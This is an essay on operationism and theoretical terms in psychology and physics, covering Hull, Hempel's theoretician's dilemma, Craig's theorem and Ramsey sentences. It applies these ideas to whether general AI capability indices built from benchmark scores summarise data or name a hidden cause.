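Whether a concept is stated in an equation or in words does not always show whether it summarises data or adds a hypothesis. Nobody can use the kinetic theory's equations containing m and v without knowing that these symbols stand for the mass and speed of particles. Skinner gave no equation for emotion and called it a "state", but he said only what brings the state on and how it changes behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl count his concept as a pure intervening variable.

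### Libido

A writer can introduce a concept as a summary and later treat it as a cause without saying that its meaning has changed. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is libido in psychoanalysis. A writer may introduce it as a collective name for a person's sexual needs, which commits him to very little. Later he says that libido flows, gets dammed up, returns to earlier channels and turns into anxiety, and he explains a patient's symptoms by these events, which could not happen to a mere collective name.

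MacCorquodale and Meehl consider it naive to object that nobody can observe libido, since the same objection would rule out much of modern science. They complain instead that psychoanalysts never state openly that libido behaves like a fluid, but bring in its properties one at a time as they need them. Once stated openly, the hypothesis is hard to believe, because the nervous system contains no fluid-filled pipes. They admit that this judgment is a guess about the future, since some process in the nerves might turn out to have the same formal properties. They conclude that an intervening variable only has to be convenient, but that a hypothetical construct should fit what is already known in other sciences.

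Psychologists who try to avoid hidden causes can also slip from summarizing data into hypothesizing about such causes. MacCorquodale and Meehl listed Tolman's "demand" among the pure intervening variables, as his own definition required. But Green quotes Tolman admitting, near the end of his career, that his intervening variables came mainly from his own conscious experience. He had apparently been thinking about what it is like to want food, though his definitions mentioned only hours without food and crossings of an electrified grid.

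A recent case comes from behaviour analysis, the field that Skinner founded. In *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020) examine the idea that rewards increase the "strength" of a response. Palmer, who defends the idea, calls response strength a hypothetical construct. But he also writes that it reflects the variables that control behaviour and is not an independent property of the response, which would make it an intervening variable. On the same page, he says that some behaviour seems to be controlled by a property of responses that have not yet occurred. Simon and colleagues ask whether response strength is supposed to be like resistance or like Neptune, which two astronomers proposed, before anyone had identified it, to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

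They would drop the concept of response strength, because as a description it has no advantage over the rate or probability of a response. It is also unclear what the concept would describe. They ask whether whispering to a neighbour through a whole lecture is a stronger or weaker response than shouting out one answer in four years of study. The answer depends on whether strength is measured by loudness, which favours the shout, or by duration, which favours the whispering. A psychologist who thinks that one of them must really be stronger has gone beyond describing behaviour.

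### What summaries cannot explain

Operational definitions allow intervening variables but exclude hypothetical constructs, because a concept that means nothing beyond a procedure has no surplus meaning. This exclusion is a serious objection to operationism if scientists need hypothetical constructs to explain what they observe.

Summaries of data can help scientists state better laws. Hempel gives the example of specific gravity, an object's weight divided by its volume. The generalization "wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, since some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. "A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's" covers these cases correctly, and applies to other solids and liquids too. An operationist can define specific gravity with a scale and a measuring jug, and so can state this much better law.

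But suppose someone asks why a rat responds more readily today than yesterday, and a psychologist answers that its habit strength has risen from 27 to 34. Under Hull's definition, this means that the rat has had more, better or quicker rewards, and that rats respond more readily after such training. The answer connects today's behaviour with a general law but does not explain why rewards have this effect, whereas the kinetic theory does explain why gases obey PV = K.

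The theory also gives physicists a reason to expect the law to fail. If the particles themselves take up space, the law should become inaccurate when the gas is compressed so much that they fill much of its volume. Gases do depart from PV = K at high pressure. A physicist who had only the law could measure these departures and write a better equation, but would have had no reason to look for them at high pressure.

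Operationists can reply in two ways. Skinner's way was to do without hypothetical constructs. Because he assumed nothing about what happens inside an animal, no discovery about its nervous system could refute him. This position is consistent, and it protected him from mistakes like the libido theory. But it also meant that no such discovery could show why his laws held. (Whether science could in principle manage without any terms for unobserved things is a further question, partly a logical one.)

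The other reply is that hypothetical constructs only lack a procedure so far. MacCorquodale and Meehl themselves say that such things need not be unobservable in principle. Hull supposed that a rat on its way to food makes small movements that are part of eating, and that it feels them. With good enough instruments, someone could record the movements, and an operationist could then define them by the recording. Similarly, astronomers found Neptune by pointing a telescope at the predicted place.

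This reply saves claim (b), that a term without a procedure is meaningless, because the astronomers could describe a test before anyone carried it out. But it does not save claim (a), that the procedure is the whole meaning, because the astronomers needed a body massive enough to pull Uranus off its expected path, which a telescope sighting could not do.

Green regards the 1948 paper, along with Cronbach and Meehl's later one on construct validity, as an attempt to salvage operationism. This seems half right for the 1948 paper. MacCorquodale and Meehl defended the use of concepts that scientists can define by their measurements, but they also argued that psychologists may use other concepts, and that those concepts should be true.

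### Two replies from the 1950s

Melvin Marx answered in 1951 that MacCorquodale and Meehl's hypothetical constructs and intervening variables differ in degree. He accepted that hypothetical constructs can suggest experiments while a science is young, but he wanted psychologists to tie them more and more closely to operations until they became intervening variables. On this view, the two are stages in a concept's development.

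This was reasonable advice to psychologists in 1951, since many of their constructs had hardly any connection with experiments. But it does not fit the history of the molecule, which shows that better measurements can tie a concept closely to evidence without removing its surplus meaning. When physicists found ways to measure the masses and speeds of molecules, they became more confident that molecules exist. They did not conclude that "molecule" had been an abbreviation for readings of pressure and volume.

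Howard Kendler went further in 1952, in an article that called the question "What is learned?" a theoretical blind alley. Psychologists had been arguing over whether a rat in a maze learns a series of movements or something like a map. Kendler held that their concepts of learning were shorthand for the relation between training and behaviour, and that once psychologists had described that relation, no question remained about what the rat had learned. On this view the distinction would still be valid but pointless, because theories of learning could legitimately include only intervening variables.

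But the two answers can lead to different predictions. In the blocked-path situation that Tolman and his colleagues described, a rat with a map should choose the path that leads towards the food, while a rat that has learnt only movements should have no particular reason to choose it. Kendler could say that this is now a question about behaviour that an experiment can settle, and he would be right that talk of maps adds nothing to the result. But psychologists had a reason to try the experiment because they were wondering whether rats have maps.

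Kendler continued to support operational definitions. According to Green, he defended them against Leahey in the 1980s, arguing that they "need not be justified by philosophical analysis" and are valuable in research.

*Constructs and Their Vicissitudes in Educational and Psychological Measurement* (1979) nearly reverses the meanings that MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed for "intervening variables" and "hypothetical constructs". In the paper, intervening variables have operational ties to real causes such as personality traits, while hypothetical constructs summarise consistent behaviour and have no reality outside the theory. Checking which usage a writer follows is therefore worthwhile.

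### One number for every AI model

AI researchers now compute general capability indices, which combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. This number may only summarize the data, like habit strength as Hull's equation defines it, or it may represent a hidden cause, as the term "molecule" does.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings, and fitted this equation to them:

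score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it.

Suppose benchmark W has difficulty 1 and slope 1, and a model has capability 2. The predicted score is σ(1 × (2 − 1)) = σ(1), or about 0.73, which is about 366 of the 500 problems. If the model instead has capability 9 and the benchmark has difficulty 7 and slope 0.5, the predicted score is σ(0.5 × (9 − 7)), which is again σ(1). The second set of numbers comes from doubling the capability and difficulty and adding 5 to each, and halving the slope. Changing the numbers for every model and benchmark in this way leaves all the predictions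 the same, so no set of scores could be evidence for one scale over the other.

Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, giving an older benchmark called WinoGrande difficulty 0 and slope 1. GPT-4 then has capability 1.60, and GPT-5, the strongest model in their comparison, has 2.65. GPT-5's score is 66 percent higher than GPT-4's on this scale but 26 percent higher on the other, where the scores are 8.20 and 10.30, so neither percentage shows how much more capable GPT-5 is. The relative sizes of gaps between scores are the same on both scales. For example, o1-mini, which scores 2.16 on the WinoGrande scale, is about 53 percent of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on either one.

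Even comparisons between gaps depend on how the equation is written. Let A be e^C and let B be e^D. Then the same equation becomes:

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

For benchmark W this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73 as before. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, which looks like steady progress. On the A scale, the same models improved by a factor of about 1.73 a year, so each year's gain was larger than the last. A sudden break in the trend would appear on both scales, but a gradual acceleration may appear on only one. Choosing between C and A is like choosing among the 15 groupings of Hull's factors.

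If capability means only the number this calculation produces, it is close to an intervening variable. The number comes entirely from observed scores, although the calculation does more than regroup them, since it fits all the models and benchmarks at once. The number also depends on how people divide the questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though every answer would stay the same.

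Like Hull's reaction potential, the index implies a factual claim about its measures. If each score rises with a single number, every benchmark should rank the models in the same order, apart from chance, but the rankings differ. Claude models did better than the equation predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture all of a model's abilities and say they used one for simplicity. The approximation is still fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predicted and actual scores agreed with an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

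A good summary is enough for many purposes. Someone can use the equation to guess a model's score on a benchmark it has not taken, without any view about what is inside the model. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. They need a fixed level on the index to make this estimate, but they don't need to assume that the index reflects an underlying cause.

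Forecasting also requires judging whether the trend will last. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because companies then began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. To foresee the faster rise, a forecaster would have had to know what was causing the scores to increase. Those causes might be better training methods and more computing power, and they need not include a single quantity inside each model.

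Other uses do claim a cause inside the model, such as saying that it does well on many benchmarks *because* it has high general capability. Hibberd's objection about fluid reasoning applies here, since a number calculated from the scores cannot also produce them. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about principal components, which are weighted totals that statisticians choose to capture as much of the variation in a set of scores as possible. The scores determine the component, as marks on separate questions determine a total mark. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main components in nearly the same data. One roughly matched their index, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. By Borsboom's argument, Claudiness cannot make Claude good at programming. A latent variable, an unobserved quantity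 that is supposed to produce the scores, could explain them, but Borsboom has argued elsewhere that this requires the attribute to exist and cause the scores.

The difference matters when someone changes a model. Suppose a developer trains a model on the answers to benchmark W. Its score on W rises from 73 to 100 percent, and its capability index goes up a little. If the index is a summary, the rise gives no reason to expect better programming. If the developer claims that the training raised the model's general capability, and expects its other scores to improve as a result, that claim is a hypothesis about a hidden cause. The developer can test it by running the model on benchmarks that were not used in the training.

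## Whether theoretical terms can be eliminated

Engineers designing a bridge calculate the stress at points deep inside its steel girders. Stress is the force that one part of the steel exerts on the part next to it across an imagined surface, divided by the area of that surface. A rod with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres carrying a load of 10,000 newtons has an average stress of 100 newtons per square millimetre. Nobody can fit a gauge to the imagined surface, because cutting the rod open to insert one would change the stress. Engineers instead measure loads and changes of shape, and calculate the stress from a theory of how steel deforms.

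The wave function of quantum mechanics is even less closely tied to any measurement procedure. It assigns a complex number to each possible arrangement of a system's particles, and the square of that number's size determines how likely a measurement is to find them in that arrangement. Measuring one electron's position does not reveal its wave function. A physicist who prepares many electrons in the same way can reconstruct most of the function from her measurements. But multiplying the whole function by −1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so no experiment could distinguish the two versions.

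Even length has values that no measuring procedure can give. The diagonal of a square with sides of 100 centimetres is 100√2 (141.42135…) centimetres long. This number is irrational, so it does not equal any fraction, but measuring with rods always gives a fraction. Hempel points out that if the rod procedure strictly defined length, the diagonal could not have an irrational length, and physicists could not use ordinary geometry.

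Bridgman could count the engineer's calculations as paper-and-pencil operations, but then Margenau's complaint applies, that almost any concept qualifies. Einstein rejected the demand for operational definitions itself. In a 1949 volume of essays on Einstein's work, Bridgman objected that general relativity, the theory of gravity, did not meet the operational standard that special relativity had set. Einstein replied that no theory had ever given each of its assertions its own operational test, that none could, and that a theory need only imply some statements that people can test. If Einstein is right, claim (b), that a term without a procedure is meaningless, is too strict a requirement for individual terms. "Stress" needs no procedure of its own as long as the theory that contains it predicts when girders bend and crack.

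### The theoretician's dilemma

An operationist can grant Einstein's point and still ask what such words are for. The engineer starts from loads and dimensions she can measure, and ends with a prediction anyone can check by looking for cracks. Stress appears only in the steps between. Philosophers call a word an observational term if people can settle by direct observation whether it applies, as with "crack", and a theoretical term if it refers to something people do not directly observe, as with "stress".

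Psychologists had raised this question about their own theories. Hull asked in 1943 why anyone with a secure chain of equations from one observation to another should "use several equations where one would do". Skinner thought that psychologists could avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions" by relating the last link of a causal chain directly to the first. In 1958 Hempel turned these remarks into an argument, which he called the theoretician's dilemma:

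1. The theoretical terms of a theory either connect observations with one another or they do not.
2. If they do not, they are useless, and the theory can do without them.
3. If they do, a law that connects the observations directly could take their place, and the theory can again do without them.
4. Theoretical terms are therefore unnecessary.

This conclusion is weaker than claim (b), because an unnecessary word can still have a meaning. But it would give operationists most of what they want.

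Hull answered his own question by pointing out that a rat's training is over by the time it responds. He found it hard to believe that a past event could act across that gap, so he concluded that something in the rat now must carry the effect, and "habit strength" stands for it. Skinner could reply that a law can predict the rat's behaviour even if it leaves the gap unfilled. Tolman and another psychologist, Kenneth Spence, argued more modestly that the single equation would be too complicated for anyone to grasp at once, so psychologists need to build it up from simpler pieces. An operationist can accept this view, because it treats theoretical terms as a convenience.

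Hempel's case of specific gravity also favours the operationist. Suppose a block weighs 300 grams and has a volume of 400 cubic centimetres, while a sample of liquid weighs 240 grams and has a volume of 300 cubic centimetres. Their specific gravities are 0.75 and 0.8, so the block floats. The law can be rewritten without the term "specific gravity" as "a solid floats on a liquid if its weight divided by its volume is less than the liquid's". Since 300/400 is less than 240/300, the rewritten law also predicts that the block floats, and all its other predictions are the same as the original's.

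The term can be eliminated because it has a complete definition. "Stress" and "wave function" lack a complete definition in observational terms, as does any term with only a reduction sentence. To establish step 3 in general, an operationist needs a way to remove terms that nobody has fully defined, and logicians have found two.

### Craig's theorem

In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that a replacement without theoretical terms exists for almost any formally stated theory. The theory must include the sentences that connect its theoretical terms to observation, and its vocabulary is divided into words to keep and words to remove. If there are mechanical ways to tell which words are which, which sentences are axioms, and whether a sequence of sentences is a valid proof, then there is another set of axioms that contains only the words to keep and has exactly the same consequences in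 those words. For example, an engineer who uses the word "stress" to deduce facts about cracks from loads could deduce the same facts without it.

One might simply adopt all the theory's observational consequences as axioms. Unfortunately, there may be no mechanical way to tell whether a given sentence is one of them, since someone who has searched for a proof for a year may just not have reached it yet. Craig solved this problem with a trick:

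1. Number all the possible proofs in the original theory, so that a machine could write out any proof from its number.
2. Discard every proof whose last line contains a theoretical term.
3. If proof number n ends in an observational sentence S, adopt as an axiom "S and S and … and S", with S repeated n times.

Suppose proof 7 ends in "Girders of this type crack under 40 tonnes." The new axiom is seven copies of that sentence joined by "and". It has the same content as the single sentence, but anyone can check that it is an axiom by counting the copies, writing out proof 7 and confirming that its last line is the repeated sentence.

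There are infinitely many new axioms, because a theory has infinitely many consequences, and each has infinitely many proofs if we allow unnecessary steps. Hempel notes that the method gives an infinite set even when a few observational sentences would do. Axioms are normally useful because people can derive a great deal from a few of them, but here almost everything is an axiom. Craig himself wrote that his axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

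Nobody could find these axioms without the theory either, since the method starts from the theory's proofs. To follow Skinner's advice in this way, a psychologist would first have to develop a theory of hidden causes, derive its consequences, and then discard the theory.

The theorem also proves less about *theoretical* terms than it seems to, because it works however the vocabulary is divided into words to keep and words to remove. The same method would remove "thermometer" from physics and keep "molecule", but nobody would conclude from this that physicists can do without thermometers.

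### Ramsey sentences

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had found a shorter method, which appeared in 1931, the year after his death. It is easiest to follow with a small theory that Hempel made up about white phosphorus. The theory has two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30°C", and makes three claims:

- White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin.
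- Anything with an ignition temperature of 30°C bursts into flame if a thermometer in the air around it reads more than 30.
- White phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30°C.

Ramsey's method is to put a variable in place of each theoretical term and write "there are properties such that" at the front:

> There are properties X and Y such that everything with X smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin; everything with Y bursts into flame in air above 30°C; and everything with X has Y.

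This single finite sentence contains neither theoretical term and has the same observational consequences as the original theory. But Hempel thought it avoids referring to hidden things only "in letter", because anyone who asserts it still asserts that the two properties exist, with no guarantee that they are observable. He added that Ramsey had never offered the method as a way to do without theoretical concepts. Hempel nevertheless considered it perhaps the best account of what a scientific theory asserts.

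The opposite objection is that a Ramsey sentence asserts too little. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had held that we can know only the structure of the unobserved world. Newman answered that any collection of things with enough members can be arranged into any structure. Claiming only that some relation among them has a given structure therefore amounts to claiming that there are enough of them. Later philosophers saw that his argument also applies to Ramsey sentences.

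Such a claim can require little. The phosphorus sentence, for example, is true whatever the facts of chemistry, because X and Y can both be the property of being a round square. No round squares exist, so there are no exceptions to the clause that everything with X smells of garlic, and the other clauses are true for the same reason. If we add that something has X, the new sentence is true as long as at least one thing has all five characteristics and also bursts into flame in warm air, because X and Y can both be the property of doing all this. It would then be true even if there were no such element as phosphorus.

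A theory about hidden causes can be false even if all its observable consequences are true. By Newman's argument, its Ramsey sentence would still be true, provided the world contains enough things. An operationist may welcome this, having never wanted the extra content. But then the Ramsey sentence omits part of what the theory asserted, so the method has not shown that scientists can express that part without theoretical terms. Some philosophers try to restore the content by requiring the variables X and Y to stand for natural properties, the kind that figure in causes and laws, rather than any that someone can make up. This seems right, but it will not help an operationist, because no procedure defines "natural" either.

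### From a smell of garlic to a fire

Hempel accepted that Craig's method preserves every deduction from one observation to another. He answered the dilemma by arguing that scientists also use theories for inductive inferences, in which the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

Suppose a chemist finds that a lump has all five characteristics of white phosphorus. She cannot deduce that it is white phosphorus, because the theory covers only how white phosphorus behaves, and other substances might behave the same way. But she may reasonably infer, by induction, that it probably is. She can then deduce that its ignition temperature is 30°C, and so predict that it will burst into flame in air warmer than that.

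Hempel's theory of white phosphorus has no observational consequences except truths of logic, because no observations are enough to *prove* that a lump is white phosphorus. The axioms of Craig's replacement are therefore all truths of logic too, so no one can use them to predict that the lump will catch fire.

Critics have objected that this kind of inference allows too much. It relies on the principles that an observation supports any hypothesis that implies it, and that whatever supports a hypothesis also supports everything the hypothesis implies. The hypothesis that the lump smells of garlic *and* it will snow in Oslo tomorrow implies that the lump smells of garlic, so the smell supports it. The hypothesis also implies that it will snow, so the smell supports that forecast too. Hempel himself had shown in 1945 that anyone who accepts both principles without restriction must accept that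 any observation supports any statement.

The inference about phosphorus is better than the one about snow. We assume that the five characteristics rarely occur together unless the substance is white phosphorus, whereas nothing connects garlic with the weather in Oslo. Hempel relied partly on such an assumption, since he stipulated that each characteristic also occurs without some of the others. But his three-part theory doesn't include the claim that the combination is rare in other substances, and the chemist also needs that claim or some evidence for it.

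An operationist can also write an inductive law: "Nearly everything with these five characteristics bursts into flame in air above 30°C." This law contains no theoretical term and supports the same prediction. To discover the ignition temperature of white phosphorus, chemists presumably had to heat some samples that they had identified by characteristics like these, in which case they already had evidence for the direct law.

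I think this reply shows that the example doesn't prove that induction requires theoretical terms. But without the theoretical term, the chemist needs a separate direct law about how often fire follows each combination of characteristics someone might observe, such as the smell alone or the smell and the burns. Five characteristics make 2⁵ − 1 = 31 such combinations. With the term, the chemist can ask how strongly the evidence indicates white phosphorus, and then use one law about white phosphorus.

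This strengthens Hempel's other two reasons for keeping theoretical terms, economy and fruitfulness. White phosphorus also glows faintly in damp air. A chemist who discovers this can add one sentence to her theory and immediately treat a glow as a warning of fire, whereas a chemist with only direct laws must find out separately whether glowing things burst into flame. Carnap had seen a similar advantage in partial definitions. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite even argued that complete definitions would make a theory impossible to extend, but Hempel replied that scientists can always change a definition.

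Theoretical terms do not always bring these advantages. Hempel imagined a "learning theory" made of the uninterpreted axioms of a geometry and a single connecting sentence: "If these axioms hold, then so do the following laws of learning." The theory implies all the laws, but the geometry could be removed without loss.

Hempel concluded that the dilemma fails at step 3, which assumes that a theory's only purpose is to connect observations deductively. Theoretical terms also make theories more economical and fruitful, which gives scientists a good reason to keep using them. This is a weaker reason to believe that the things they refer to exist, because economy and fruitfulness matter to people with limited time and memory. A being that could survey an infinite list of axioms might not need theoretical terms.

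### Hempel's second thoughts

In the 1958 paper, Hempel treated a theory as a set of axioms in theoretical terms, plus sentences that connect those terms to observation. *On Hempel on Hempel* (Lutz 2024) reports that he abandoned this picture in four lectures between 1965 and 1971. He came to prefer dividing a theory into "internal principles", which describe the hidden processes, and "bridge principles", which link them to things that scientists could describe before they had the theory. Those descriptions need not be observational. Describing hydrogen's light by its wavelengths, for example, relies on earlier physics. By 1971 Hempel thought that the problem of specifying what theoretical terms mean "rests on a mistaken presupposition and thus requires no solution".

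Lutz argues that the new picture is largely the old one, and that Hempel misdescribed his own earlier work. He has a good case about observation, since Hempel had already written in 1958 that the words to keep might be observational, but that "we need not insist on this". The dilemma remains even if those words are not observational, because Craig's theorem works for any division of the vocabulary.

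The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* says that Hempel was very willing to reconsider earlier positions in his late papers, including two from 1988. One of these papers concerns what he called provisos. A theory of magnetism leads us to expect that two bar magnets hanging near each other will line up, but only if no other force disturbs them, and "force" is itself a theoretical term. If most predictions depend on such conditions, theories have few purely observational consequences. Craig's and Ramsey's methods for eliminating theoretical terms guarantee only those consequences, so they would preserve much less of a theory's use than Hempel had assumed in 1958.

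### Fifty loadings or 2,450 slopes

AI evaluators face a practical version of the dilemma. Suppose they have many models' scores on 50 benchmarks, one of which is W. If they follow Skinner, they will predict each benchmark directly from each of the others, which takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 slopes. If they standardize the scores, only 1,225 different numbers are needed, because the slope from W to another benchmark then equals the slope in the other direction. Alternatively, they can suppose that one unobserved capability, a common factor, influences all the scores. They then need only 50 loadings, the correlations between each benchmark and the factor. If W has a loading of 0.9 and another benchmark 0.8, the two should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

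Such a large saving is possible only because the factor model rules out most patterns of scores. If four benchmarks, A to D, have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation of A and B times that of C and D is 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024. The correlation of A and C times that of B and D is 0.63 × 0.48, which is also 0.3024. The model makes these two products equal whatever the loadings are, and the factor does not appear in the equation. An operationist could therefore drop the factor and keep the equations. But for 50 benchmarks he would need 1,225 − 50 = 1,175 independent equations, and they would give about as little insight as Craig's axioms.

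Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how well the factors predict. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares several ways of modelling capability, using the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor model explains the scores by unobserved capabilities and measurement error. Another method condenses the scores into principal components, which make no separate allowance for error. Kearns's own model includes both capabilities and error, and also lets a language model's size influence its capabilities.

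The ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared and tended to rise with size. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But his model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which scores tend to rise. When he rescaled the scores and left size out, the shares were 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the rescaling, rather than size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

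To test prediction, Kearns left out one group of tasks at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He fitted each method to the lowest 80 percent of scores on the missing group and then predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between his model and principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it came from a single group of tasks.

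Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure something distinct. Zhu used the scores of 96 AI model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The same model at two reasoning-effort settings counts as two configurations. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing the data with two tests.

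The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own once the effect of release date is removed from the scores. A factor passed only if it accounted for more variation than chance would produce in random data. Only one general factor passed, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 scores accounted for 77.1 percent of the variation in the missing scores, three factors accounted for 80.8 percent, and the first factor alone accounted for only 11.0 percent. The gain from three factors over the average was small but statistically clear with the linear methods, which predicted best. The average did better with two methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved the linear predictions of the non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information is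 not specific to economic work.

The two tests give different results because they have different requirements. A gain of a few points of accuracy can be real even if the pattern behind it is too weak to count as a separate factor in 96 configurations. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims validity for a benchmark state which test it passed.

The plain average poses a problem for the latent variable. It has no surplus meaning, since it is calculated directly from the scores, and it is just as economical, because evaluators need only one slope from the average to each benchmark. Neither study compared its factors with direct prediction from the other benchmarks' separate scores, which is the comparison the dilemma calls for. On this evidence, a single general number is justified by its economy, but there is not yet predictive evidence that it measures an unobserved capability.

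To do so, it would have to predict something that the average does not. For example, if training raises only a general capability, each standardized score should rise in proportion to its benchmark's loading. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 should then gain three times as much as one with a loading of 0.3.

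## Judging concepts by the laws they enter

Hempel defended theoretical terms by pointing to what they contribute to a theory. He held measurable quantities to the same standard, and it is easy to invent one that fails it. He set out this account in *Fundamentals of Concept Formation in Empirical Science* (1952) and returned to it in *A Logical Appraisal of Operationism* (1954) and the textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966).

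Hempel agreed with operationists that a scientific term needs public criteria of application. According to Michigan Tech's outline, this means that any competent observer can carry out the test and the result does not depend on who does it. For example, anyone can dip blue litmus paper into a liquid and see whether it turns red. Hempel called this connection with observation "empirical import". The biologist Hans Driesch proposed that a non-physical agent, which he called "entelechy", guided the growth of embryos. The concept lacked empirical import because Driesch never specified what anyone should expect to see when an entelechy was at work.

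### Height times age

To show that public criteria are not enough, Hempel invented a quantity called "hage", a person's height in millimetres multiplied by their age in years. Someone who is 1,700 millimetres tall and 40 years old has a hage of

1,700 × 40 = 68,000.

A person's hage is their height in millimetres multiplied by their age in years. Anyone with a tape measure and a birth certificate can check it, and two people who do so will agree almost exactly. But a 40-year-old who is 1,700 millimetres tall and a 50-year-old who is 1,360 millimetres tall both have a hage of 68,000, and there is no known law about what they have in common.

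Multiplying two measurements is legitimate. Physicists, for example, multiply mass by velocity to get momentum. A 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres a second has the same momentum as a 3-kilogram ball moving at 2 metres a second, and a steady opposing force of 6 newtons will stop either one in one second.

Momentum has a great deal of systematic import, the power to enter into general laws and theories, and hage has none. Hage shows that a scientist who has given a term a clear procedure may still have a worthless concept. It does not refute claim (a), that the procedure is the whole meaning, and an operationist can fairly reply that he never promised every defined term would be useful.

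### Knots and threads

Hempel pictured a science as a net in which the concepts are knots and the laws are threads, which he called "nomic threads" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Mass, for example, is tied to force and acceleration by Newton's second law, and to energy by special relativity. Other threads tie parts of the net to observation. Hage is tied only to height and age, in both cases by definition.

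Viewing concepts as connected by a network of laws explains why nobody can list all the tests for a concept. Once physicists know a law connecting temperature with the colour of a glowing furnace, they can use the colour to measure temperature, and a law discovered later may give them another method. Hempel concluded that the bridge principles of a theory give its terms an indefinite variety of criteria. Bridgman would count a new concept for each procedure, whereas Hempel treats a new procedure as another criterion for the same concept.

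This view also explains how scientists can drop the procedure they started with, since the concept's other connections within the theory still identify it. Hempel wrote that the growth of a theory often requires "a modification of the operational criteria originally adopted" for its central concepts.

### The lengthening day

Until 1960 the second was defined as 1/86,400 of an average solar day, and astronomers kept time by the Earth's rotation. This procedure set the unit of time and also determined which stretches of time are equal, since any two average days had the same length by definition.

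But the Moon kept drifting from the positions astronomers calculated for it. In 1939 the astronomer Harold Spencer Jones showed that the Sun and Mercury drifted too. After he allowed for the effect of the tides on the Moon's orbit, each of the three drifted in proportion to its speed. A bad clock would produce this pattern. The Moon moves across the sky by about 0.55 arcseconds every second and the Sun by about 0.04 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If the clock is 10 seconds slow, the Moon will appear 5.5 arcseconds ahead of its calculated place and the Sun 0.4. Astronomers concluded that the Earth's rotation is irregular and, over the long run, slowing down.

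The average day gets longer by roughly 1.7 thousandths of a second per century. Over a century, the days are therefore longer than the first one by an average of 0.85 thousandths, and a clock that follows the Earth loses

0.00085 × 36,525 days = 31 seconds.

In 1960 physicists redefined the second as a fraction of the year 1900, and in 1967 as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from caesium atoms.

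An operationist who kept the old procedure would have to say that the day is constant and that the Moon, the Sun, Mercury and every caesium clock are speeding up together. No observation could refute him, but he would need a new law for an acceleration without a known cause, whereas tidal friction explains why the Earth slows down. Bridgman could say instead that physicists adopted a new concept of time and kept the old name. This does not explain why they used caesium time in the old equations of motion and expected it to work better. They were looking for a procedure to fit a quantity that already appeared in the laws.

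### Regularities that come too easily

Hempel's standard is harder to apply than his example suggests, because hage does correlate with other traits, such as vocabulary. A ten-year-old who is 1,400 millimetres tall has a hage of 14,000, a five-year-old who is 1,100 millimetres tall has one of 5,500, and the ten-year-old almost certainly knows more words. Hage can also appear in an accepted law. Height is hage divided by age, so "lung capacity increases with height" is equivalent to "lung capacity increases with hage divided by age". If a concept only has to occur in true generalizations, hage meets the standard as well as height does.

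Hempel therefore has to require that a concept make the laws simpler or stronger. The rewritten law about lungs is longer than the original and predicts nothing more. Age and height separately predict a child's vocabulary at least as well as their product does. Momentum passes this test because the product of mass and velocity appears in the laws of collisions, rockets and recoiling guns.

He also has to exclude generalizations that are true by accident. His textbook example is that all the rocks in a certain box contain iron. This may be true, but it gives no reason to think that another rock would contain iron if someone put it in the box, whereas a law supports predictions of this kind.

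Nor can anyone judge a new concept by laws that have not yet been discovered. In 1900 an element's atomic number was little more than its place in a list. In 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley found that the square root of the frequency of an element's X-rays rises by nearly equal steps from each number to the next, and physicists came to understand the number as the electric charge of the nucleus. Anyone who had applied Hempel's standard strictly in 1900 might have rejected atomic number along with hage.

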